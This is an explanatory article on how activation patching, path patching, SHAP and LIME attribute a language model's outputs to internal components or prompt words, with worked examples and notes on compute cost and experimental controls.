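# Activation patching, SHAP and LIME as explanations of large language models, and what they cost to compute

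## What it means to explain a language model by perturbing it

Activation patching, SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining why a language model produced a particular output. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training sets its parameters, often many billions of them, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why one prompt leads to one answer. All three methods therefore perturb, or change, something, run the model again and compare the outputs. LIME and SHAP, as people mostly apply them to language models, perturb the prompt, while activation patching perturbs the numbers the model computes on its way from the prompt to the answer.

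### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A convenient prompt for showing how they work is "The nurse said that", which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used to study gender bias. A biased model is much more likely to continue it with "she" than with "he".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This example treats each of the four words as one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original vector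 and the outputs of all the layers so far, and notes that the stream does no processing itself.

Each layer then adds to the total twice. The first addition comes from attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention heads move information between tokens. The model has to predict the next word from the vector at "that", which initially contains nothing about a nurse, so attention heads have to add that information.

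The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and converts the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the whole computation as a sum:

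logits = (starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs) × output matrix

Each head's term in the sum measures only the head's direct contribution. A head in the third layer also changes the input to every later layer, and those effects appear in the later layers' terms. To measure the head's full effect, one has to change its output and rerun the rest of the computation.

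In what follows, a component is any internal part that a method can score in this way, such as a layer, a head or a neuron. Its activation is the numbers it outputs at a given position on a given prompt. Newer models vary the parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, mentions the grouped-query attention of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts blocks of DeepSeek-V3, which replace one large MLP with many smaller ones and use only a few of them for each token. Such changes affect what happens inside a block, but the block still adds its result to the stream.

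### Forward pass, metric, gradient, backward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from input tokens to output scores. Perturbation methods consist almost entirely of forward passes, so the forward pass is the natural unit for measuring how much compute an explanation takes.

A forward pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, too many to compare by eye, so every method needs a metric, which is a single number computed from the output. Vig and colleagues used the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Other common choices are the probability of the correct answer and the difference between the logits of two candidate words. The choice matters because an explanation accounts only for the metric. For example, a component that doubles the probabilities of both "he" and "she" has no effect on their ratio, so an explanation based on that ratio would miss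 it.

The gradient of the metric gives the rate at which the metric would change if one number inside the model, or in a token's vector, changed slightly. A backward pass computes these rates for all such numbers together, working from the output back towards the input. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that a backward pass takes between one and three times as much computation as a forward pass, and most often about twice as much. The ratio is usually near two because each layer requires one multiplication for the gradient of its weights and another for the gradient of its inputs. That estimate is for training, whereas an explanation usually doesn't need the weight gradients, so a ratio of two is, if anything, too high here.

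Gradients take little compute, but they describe the effect of tiny changes, and deleting a word or replacing a head's output is a larger change. Where the metric has flattened out, the gradient can be close to zero even for an input that matters a great deal. This problem is called saturation.

### Change one thing and compare

Vig and colleagues tested the nurse prompt and found that the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1, so changing one word multiplied the metric by more than ninety.

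The reasoning is that of a controlled experiment, with an advantage that medicine lacks. A patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so a drug trial has to compare different people. A model can process the same prompt under both conditions, with everything else identical. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. For a quantity that varies by degrees they define the indirect effect of an internal variable z on a metric m, given the input x:

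indirect effect = m(x, with z at its natural value) − m(x, with z set to some other value)

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the "other value" in the second term, because a component has no neutral "off" setting. The experimenter can set its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to the value it takes on a different prompt, and these are different experiments. Removing words raises the same problem. Deleting "nurse" leaves "The said that", so the result partly reflects the model's response to ungrammatical English.

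*Explaining by Removing* (2020) distinguishes methods that perturb inputs by three choices: how the method removes something, which model behaviour it measures, and how it combines the measurements into a score. The framework covers only the removal of input features, but the same choices describe activation patching well enough. The table compares the two families, replacing the measured behaviour, which the user can choose freely in both, with the access each family needs.

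| | Activation patching | LIME and SHAP on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The activation of a layer, head or neuron | Words, tokens or longer parts of the prompt |
| What replaces it | The same component's activation from another run | Nothing, a mask token, or substitute text |
| How results become a score | The change in the metric after the replacement | LIME: coefficients of a simple model fitted to many outputs. SHAP: the average change from adding a part to different sets of other parts |
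| Access needed | The weights, or some other way to overwrite activations in mid-run | Outputs only, as long as they yield a number to use as the metric |

In practice, the choice of method often depends on access to the model, shown in the last row. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface can run LIME on it but can't patch its activations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) accordingly classes research on internal mechanisms as model-specific, unlike model-agnostic methods, which work regardless of the underlying model.

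The two families of methods also explain different things. Barez and colleagues point out that SHAP and LIME indicate which parts of the input matter, but not how the model uses them. A high score for "nurse" is compatible with many internal routes from that word to "she". Patching can narrow down the route, but a list of important heads does not show which words of a long prompt activated them.

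### Where the methods came from

LIME and SHAP are older than the language models that people now apply them to. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier while treating it as a black box. In one example, a program sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how the program would do on other text.

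Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, consisting of a baseline plus one number for each input feature that is present. They proved that only one explanation of this kind has three properties they considered desirable, one of which is that the explanation adds up to the model's output. Its numbers are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP is their name for the use of Shapley values on model inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the explanation is unique only for a given value function, the rule that gives the model's output when only some features are present. Two people who remove words in different ways can therefore get different Shapley values for the same model and input,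 even if both calculate them correctly.

To study internal components, researchers in the late 2010s mostly used probes, small classifiers trained to extract a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the outcome. The aspirin is the intermediate variable. In their study of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019, the intermediate variables were neurons and attention heads. They found that much of the gender-bias effect passed through relatively few of these components, some of which amplified one another.

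In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They called their method causal tracing, and the more general name for this kind of experiment is activation patching. They added noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which damaged the prediction, and then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. In tests of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

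### One set of techniques or several fields

The two lines of work developed in different research communities with different vocabularies. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this separation is largely a historical accident. They say researchers have arrived at the same three techniques whether they attribute a model's behaviour to its input, its training data or its internal components.

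The first technique is perturbation. SHAP removes parts of the input, causal tracing alters the model's components, and the corresponding method for training data deletes an example and retrains the model. The second technique uses gradients to avoid running a separate experiment for each perturbation. Attribution patching, for instance, estimates the effects of patching from two forward passes and one backward pass. The third technique is linear approximation, which fits a simple additive model to the outcomes of many perturbations. LIME does this for inputs, datamodels for training examples, and COAR for components.

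If the three problems share their techniques, a solution to one may also work for the others, and Zhang and colleagues use the gaps in their scheme as a list of things to try. For example, researchers have applied Shapley values to all three problems, but have applied several related ideas from game theory only to inputs. All three areas also struggle with the amount of computation required, and their methods can give different scores on different runs when they rely on random sampling.

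Zhang and colleagues also discuss the case against their view. The three areas have their own purposes and natural points of comparison (component attribution with network pruning, for example, or data attribution with the selection of training data), and they may do just as well apart. Some methods use none of the three techniques, and the techniques themselves overlap, since LIME perturbs the input before fitting a model to the results. These objections do little to weaken the claim about techniques, which the examples support, but sharing techniques does not make one kind of score a substitute for another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose input scores show no reliance on a sensitive attribute even though its components encode biased patterns.

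### Why the cost matters

Each comparison in these methods requires another run of the model. The simplest way to score the words of a prompt is to remove them one at a time. This takes one forward pass per token, and Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes list the computation required as a drawback. LIME and SHAP require more passes because they remove words in many combinations. For activation patching, the number of runs is the number of components multiplied by the number of token positions.

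The computation needed for a single run matters just as much. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest, a fairly simple classifier, in under three seconds on a laptop using 5,000 perturbed samples. For Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, one explanation took about ten minutes. Mueller and colleagues note that causal methods became popular around 2020, when developers began making their models much larger, so the experiments required more computation just as more people wanted to run them.

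## How activation patching scores an internal component

A standard test sentence for activation patching is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this kind in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They called the task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

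### Three runs and a formula

The experimenter first needs a second prompt that is very similar but leads to a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". The original is called the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt. They have the same number of tokens, so every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The metric for both prompts is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", even though "John" is the right answer to the corrupted prompt.

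1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the activations of all the components of interest, and read the metric.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and read the metric.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean one. Let all later layers compute as usual and read the metric.

The first two runs serve for every component, and only the third has to be done again for each new one. The effect of the patch is the difference between the second and third readings:

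effect = m(patched) − m(corrupted)

To compare results across prompts, researchers usually divide this by the whole gap between the two prompts:

normalised score = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, Wang and colleagues found two heads that consistently push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name, and restoring such a head can give a negative score. The score is unstable when the two prompts give almost the same metric, because the denominator is then close to zero.

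### Denoising and noising

Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. Noising is the reverse: the experimenter runs the clean prompt, puts in the component's corrupted activation, and measures how much of the gap the model loses:

normalised noising score = [m(clean) − m(patched)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Denoising and noising can produce very different scores for the same head. In an invented example, the metric is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, a gap of 4.0. Denoising a head raises the metric from −1.0 to 1.0, while noising it lowers the metric from 3.0 to 2.6.

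- Denoising: (1.0 − (−1.0)) / 4.0 = 0.5, so the head restores half the gap.
- Noising: (3.0 − 2.6) / 4.0 = 0.1, so corrupting the head removes a tenth of the gap.

Both numbers are correct. The first measures the effect of the head's clean output while the rest of the model processes the wrong prompt. The second measures how much the model's performance drops when only this head's output is wrong. The numbers may differ because another head does the same job, so either one is enough.

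Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates to explain the difference between noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own experience with the method. Suppose a component C produces the right output if either A or B is working. Noising A alone has no effect, because B still works, but denoising A alone restores the behaviour. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour.

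Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched every head on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, where the corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. Head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero) copies the right name to the output. Denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. Head 5 in layer 5 showed the opposite pattern. It ranked second of 144 heads by noising, but its denoising effect was only 0.020. The gap between a head's two scores is an interaction term, the part of its effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model.

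Some redundancy appears only when part of the model is disabled. Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the main heads that copy the right name, which they called name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of this kind of self-repair in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. In such cases, noising usually still detects the original component, but the score understates how much that component contributes in the intact model.

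Denoising can also mislead, because a component can score highly by passing on a result that earlier components computed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron recognises the combination. Denoising the neuron is enough to restore "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects what the head copied, whereas denoising only the head has no effect because "Peace" is still corrupted.

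### What to put in the activation's place

The simplest replacement for an activation is zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, and suggested that later parts of the model may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant. They instead replaced each activation with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. Averaging removes whatever varies between the sentences, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is copying a name. They averaged separately for each sentence template, because the fifth word, for example, can be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

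*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists further replacement values, including a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's predictions. The choice can change the results considerably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ranking heads by their individual effects picks out the known backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with activations drawn at random from other prompts, 0.699 with random numbers of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with averages.

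Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in activations from a matched prompt rather than zeros or averages, because the experimenter can then choose what changes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the sentence change the language and keep the landmark. Setting an activation to zero removes all of this information at once, so a drop in performance does not show which part mattered.

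Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, to replacing the subject's name with a similar one of the same length. Such choices had varied from paper to paper, and to their knowledge this was the first systematic study of them. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP scores around layer 16, while the peak was hardly noticeable with swapped names. Across the settings they tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

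Zhang and Nanda used the Mary-and-John task to investigate why swapping tokens and adding noise give different results. On clean prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap they attended just as selectively, but to the other name. After noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information, perhaps because such inputs never occur in training. They called this evidence tentative and did not dismiss earlier results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak. They recommended swapping tokens whenever a suitable counterpart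 exists.

### What the corrupted prompt changes

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In both Mary-and-John prompts the next word should be a name, so a head that only makes names in general more likely would score about zero. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this type of sentence. The table adapts them to the prompt used here, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

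| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | The right answer is now John, who is mentioned second instead of first | Where the model represents the right name or its position |
| John, Mary, Mary | The right answer is now John, still the person mentioned first | Where the model represents the right name, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Alice | No name occurs twice | Where the model detects the repetition |
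| Alice, Bob, Carol | All the names, and the repetition | All components involved in the task |

Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name movers when they swapped the repeated name. When they changed the other two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three name movers. The corruption also affects how much denoising and noising disagree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically when names were swapped, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation dropped to 0.509, and to as low as 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

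Two corruptions can change the right answer in the same way but locate different components. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, started from the prompt "The number of a's in apple is". Replacing "apple" with "ada" changes the right answer from one to two, and so does asking about p's instead of a's. Patching with the first pair of prompts locates components that depend on the word, while the second pair locates components that depend on the letter being counted.

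Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes while exploring, since these show what each component responds to. To confirm a finished explanation, they recommend varying everything it mentions, corrupting all the components it leaves out, and checking that the behaviour persists.

### Logit difference or probability

Because the logits are roughly a sum of contributions from the components, a head can add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but the resulting change in a probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to one logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises a probability of 0.2% only to about 1.5%.

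Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with a swapped name, the corrupted run gave the originally correct name a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could lower that by at most 0.03, too little to stand out from the variation between heads. They found both of the harmful heads that Wang and colleagues had reported when they used logit difference, but only one when they used probability. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and they found neither head using probability.

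The choice of metric can also change which tokens in the prompt appear to matter most. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, at each token of the subject's name. The last token of the name had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured logit difference. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall at that last token, so their use of probability may explain part of the concentration they saw.

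Logit difference can also give credit to a patch that restores nothing. In the invented example above, the corrupted run starts at −1.0 because the model favours "John". A patch that disrupts the computation and leaves the model with no preference between the names would move the metric to 0, giving a normalised score of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) used a stricter safeguard for prompts with if-then rules. They counted a change of answer only if the two candidate words together still had at least 30% of the probability.

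Both guides prefer logit difference to probability. Heimersheim and Nanda add that extra metrics take very little computation once the forward pass is done, so it makes sense to record several and look into any disagreement between them.

### Sweeping over layers and positions

An attention head produces an output at every token position, and an experimenter can replace all of these outputs or only one. Replacing all of them takes one run per head and shows whether the head matters. Replacing them one at a time also shows at which positions it matters. Wang and colleagues found, for instance, that the name mover heads matter at the final token, while the heads that detect a repeated name matter at the name's second occurrence.

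*PatchLens* (2026) notes that researchers sweep over layers, positions and prompt pairs instead of reporting a single patch. They usually display the results as a heat map with a row for each layer and a column for each token. For each cell, they run the corrupted prompt, replace the residual stream after that layer at that token with its value from the clean run, and colour the cell by the normalised score.

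The Mary-and-John prompt has 14 tokens, counting the comma, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so the map has 168 cells and takes 168 patched runs. Much of the map is predictable. The two prompts are identical before the second "John", the tenth token, and the model passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first nine columns must be exactly zero. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the final token alone, so in that row the final token scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

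Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the second "John", and by the end, the only difference that matters is at the final token. The map's cells between these points show which layers move the difference. Wang and colleagues traced much of this transfer to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which read from the repeated name and write to the final position. Thavarasa and Sukumar saw a similar movement in Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google model. Their prompts gave a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by a number. Patching at the number changed the answer most often in layers 14 and 15 and had no effect by layer 20. At the last token, layers 21 and 22 carried the result of the comparison, and from layer 23 the patched activation carried the answer word.

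Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers together, which makes the map of effects clearer but changes what each cell means. When Zhang and Nanda patched 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLPs of GPT-2 XL together, the joint effect peaked 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times higher than the sum of the MLPs' separate effects. A bright cell in such a map shows the effect of the whole group of layers, and they advise trying single layers first. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving on to heads or neurons only where patching it has an effect. For large models, they suggest speeding up the search with attribution patching.

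### Nodes, edges and paths

In all the experiments so far, every later part of the model receives the replaced activation. Such an experiment scores a node in the network of components but does not show which connections, or edges, carry the effect. For example, head A might influence the output only through head B, or it might influence the output directly while B amplifies A's signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

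Path patching separates them by changing what one component receives from another. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique, which measures the effect of a sender head on a receiver, such as another head or the final logits, in four forward passes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted activation in place and all other heads held at their stored clean values. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
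4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, let everything after it compute normally, and read the metric.

Freezing the outputs of the other heads during the third run blocks every path through them, leaving only the direct connection, including any MLPs along the way.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first made the logits the receiver and found the three name movers and the two harmful heads. They then made the receiver the part of the name movers' computation that determines where they attend, and found the four heads in layers 7 and 8. Further steps led to a circuit of 26 heads. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Zhang and Nanda missed several of these heads when they used node patching on the same task, and concluded that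 finding the whole circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. In a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream, the output is

x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. An experimenter can change the input to any one path without changing the others. To test a hypothesis that certain paths matter, the experimenter gives all the other paths an unrelated input and measures how much the output changes.

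Researchers tested this in a small two-layer model on induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A widely used explanation of these heads involves only a few paths. It got some of the connections right but accounted for only 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process single tokens raised the share to 48.6%.

The difference between nodes and edges also matters when researchers test a finished circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Testing a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised its apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

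### Controls in current practice

Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and only in the denoising direction. Overwriting part of a model with almost anything may change the output, a more basic problem that neither guide covers in much depth. Studies from 2026 add controls to address it.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert for a points penalty. The metric compared the log-probability of choosing the expert with that of the most likely answer. In three open models, the researchers took the residual stream from a prompt with one stated penalty and inserted it into a prompt with the same question and a different penalty. They also patched between prompts that described the penalty differently.

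They chose where to patch by scanning eight layers at three positions on 128 separate questions, then fixed one layer at each of two positions before testing on 512 new ones. This prevents a common error, in which researchers pick the brightest cell of a heat map and then report its score from the same data. They patched in both directions and ran two controls. Replacing an activation with itself should change nothing, so any effect would point to a fault in the procedure. Adding a random vector of the same size as the patch's change shows how much a disturbance of that size does by itself, and they subtracted this from the result:

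adjusted effect = (patched − unpatched) − (randomly perturbed − unpatched)

Of 36 comparisons, 18 showed significant effects in the predicted direction both ways, after correction for the number of tests. A model's design can also affect patching results. In Gemma-4-E4B, one of the three models, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention information from earlier layers, so from layer 23 on, patches anywhere except the final token can't affect the output. A blank region there is not evidence about the task.

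Other controls change the heads or the source prompt. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, took activations from prompts with ten examples of a simple pattern and put them into prompts with none. In Gemma 2-2B, patching 16 selected heads out of 208 raised accuracy on one pattern from 1% to 56%, while patching randomly chosen heads left it below 1%. Wessel also took activations from prompts that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. For one group of heads in Llama 3.1-8B, these activations worked about as well as those from matching prompts, which suggests that the heads carry the rule rather than particular tokens.

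In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) provide a checklist. They ask researchers to record whether they chose each part of the analysis before or after seeing the data, and to save the patched activations as well as the resulting metric. They also recommend patching two heads together before assuming that one head's score will still hold after the other changes.

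## How SHAP and LIME score the parts of a prompt

A word's effect on a language model's output depends on the words around it. For example, "fails" makes a review sound negative, but "never fails" makes it sound positive. SHAP and LIME therefore run the model on many masked versions of the prompt, each with a different set of parts removed. Both methods turn the results into one score per part, but they weight the masked versions differently, which can change which word scores highest.

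### Scoring three words

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of "never fails to impress", and we want to score "never", "fails" and "impress", ignoring "to". The value function v is the sentiment rating when only the kept words are present. The ratings below are illustrative, and positive numbers mean positive sentiment.

| Words kept | Value |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −1 |
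| impress | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 |
| never, impress | 0 |
| fails, impress | 0 |
| all three | 3 |

The simplest score is the leave-one-out score, the change in value when one word is removed. Without "never", the phrase becomes "fails to impress" and the rating drops from 3 to 0, so "never" scores 3. Removing "fails" also lowers the rating by 3 points, and removing "impress" lowers it by 2. These scores add up to 8, although the whole phrase is worth only 3, because "never" and "fails" are valuable mainly as a pair and each word's score includes their joint effect.

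The Shapley value avoids this double counting by starting with no words and adding them one at a time. Each word gets credit for the change it makes when added. That change depends on the order in which the words are added, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

| Order of arrival | "never" adds | "fails" adds | "impress" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails, impress | −1 | 2 | 2 |
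| never, impress, fails | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| fails, never, impress | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| fails, impress, never | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| impress, never, fails | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| impress, fails, never | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |

The averages add up to 3, the value of the whole phrase. "Impress" now ranks first, whereas the leave-one-out scores put it last. Both rankings are valid because a leave-one-out score measures the effect of one edit to the actual phrase, while a Shapley value also includes the effects of edits to shorter phrases. Some of these are odd, such as "never impress", where adding "never" lowers the rating.

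### The formula and the four axioms

For a prompt with n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is a weight, and *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among language models that work together, explains where it comes from. The weight is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the three-word example it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one word and 1/3 for the set of two. For "never" this gives (1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(2) + (1/6)(−2) + (1/3)(3) = 2/3, the same as the average in the table.

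Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only scoring rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the full prompt minus the value of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that make the same change to every set of other parts get the same score. "Never" and "fails" are such a pair.
- **Null player:** a part that never changes the value scores zero.
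- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

When the metric is the sum of the log-probabilities of several output tokens, linearity lets one explain each token separately and add the scores. Leave-one-out scores satisfy every axiom except efficiency, so the main reason to use the Shapley value, which takes more computation, is to get scores that add up to the total change in the metric.

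Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in this way. They described a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. When both symptoms are present, each has a Shapley value of 1, the average of +5 (if it is added first) and −3 (if it is added second). The most common answer among 30 people agreed much better with the SHAP values than with those of the competing method. This is evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit, but the test did not examine how a model combines its inputs.

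### Sampling orders, or fitting a regression

Calculating SHAP scores exactly requires the value of every mask, and each extra part of the prompt doubles the number of masks. For all but the shortest prompts, people estimate the scores from a sample of masks.

One way is to sample orders. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in Captum, an open-source library from Meta. The program picks a random order, starts from the empty or baseline prompt, adds the parts one by one, and records the change each part makes. It repeats this for more orders and averages each part's changes. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The changes within any single order always add up to v(all) − v(none), because the intermediate values cancel, so efficiency holds however few orders the program samples. Symmetry can fail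 when the program samples only some of the orders. With only the first and last orders in the table above, the estimates are 1 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 2 for "impress", even though "never" and "fails" play identical roles.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression. It fits a linear model to the values of the masks:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the mask keeps part i and 0 if it removes it. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the fit covers all masks and minimises the squared error with the weights

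π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of masks that keep |S| parts. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full prompt. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) handles this by turning those two masks into constraints, so that φ₀ must equal v(none) and all the coefficients together must equal v(all).

With three words, each of the six remaining masks has a weight of 1/3. The method then finds the three numbers that add up to 3 and fit the other six values as closely as possible, which are again 2/3, 2/3 and 5/3. In longer prompts the weights differ widely. With ten parts, a mask that keeps one part has a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the intuition that a single part's effect is easiest to see when nearly all the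 other parts are absent or nearly all are present.

In practice KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of masks, and each mask helps estimate all the scores. Lundberg and Lee compared this method with sampling orders separately for each feature, using the same number of model evaluations. KernelSHAP's estimates were more accurate on both decision trees they tested, one using 10 input features and the other using 3 out of 100.

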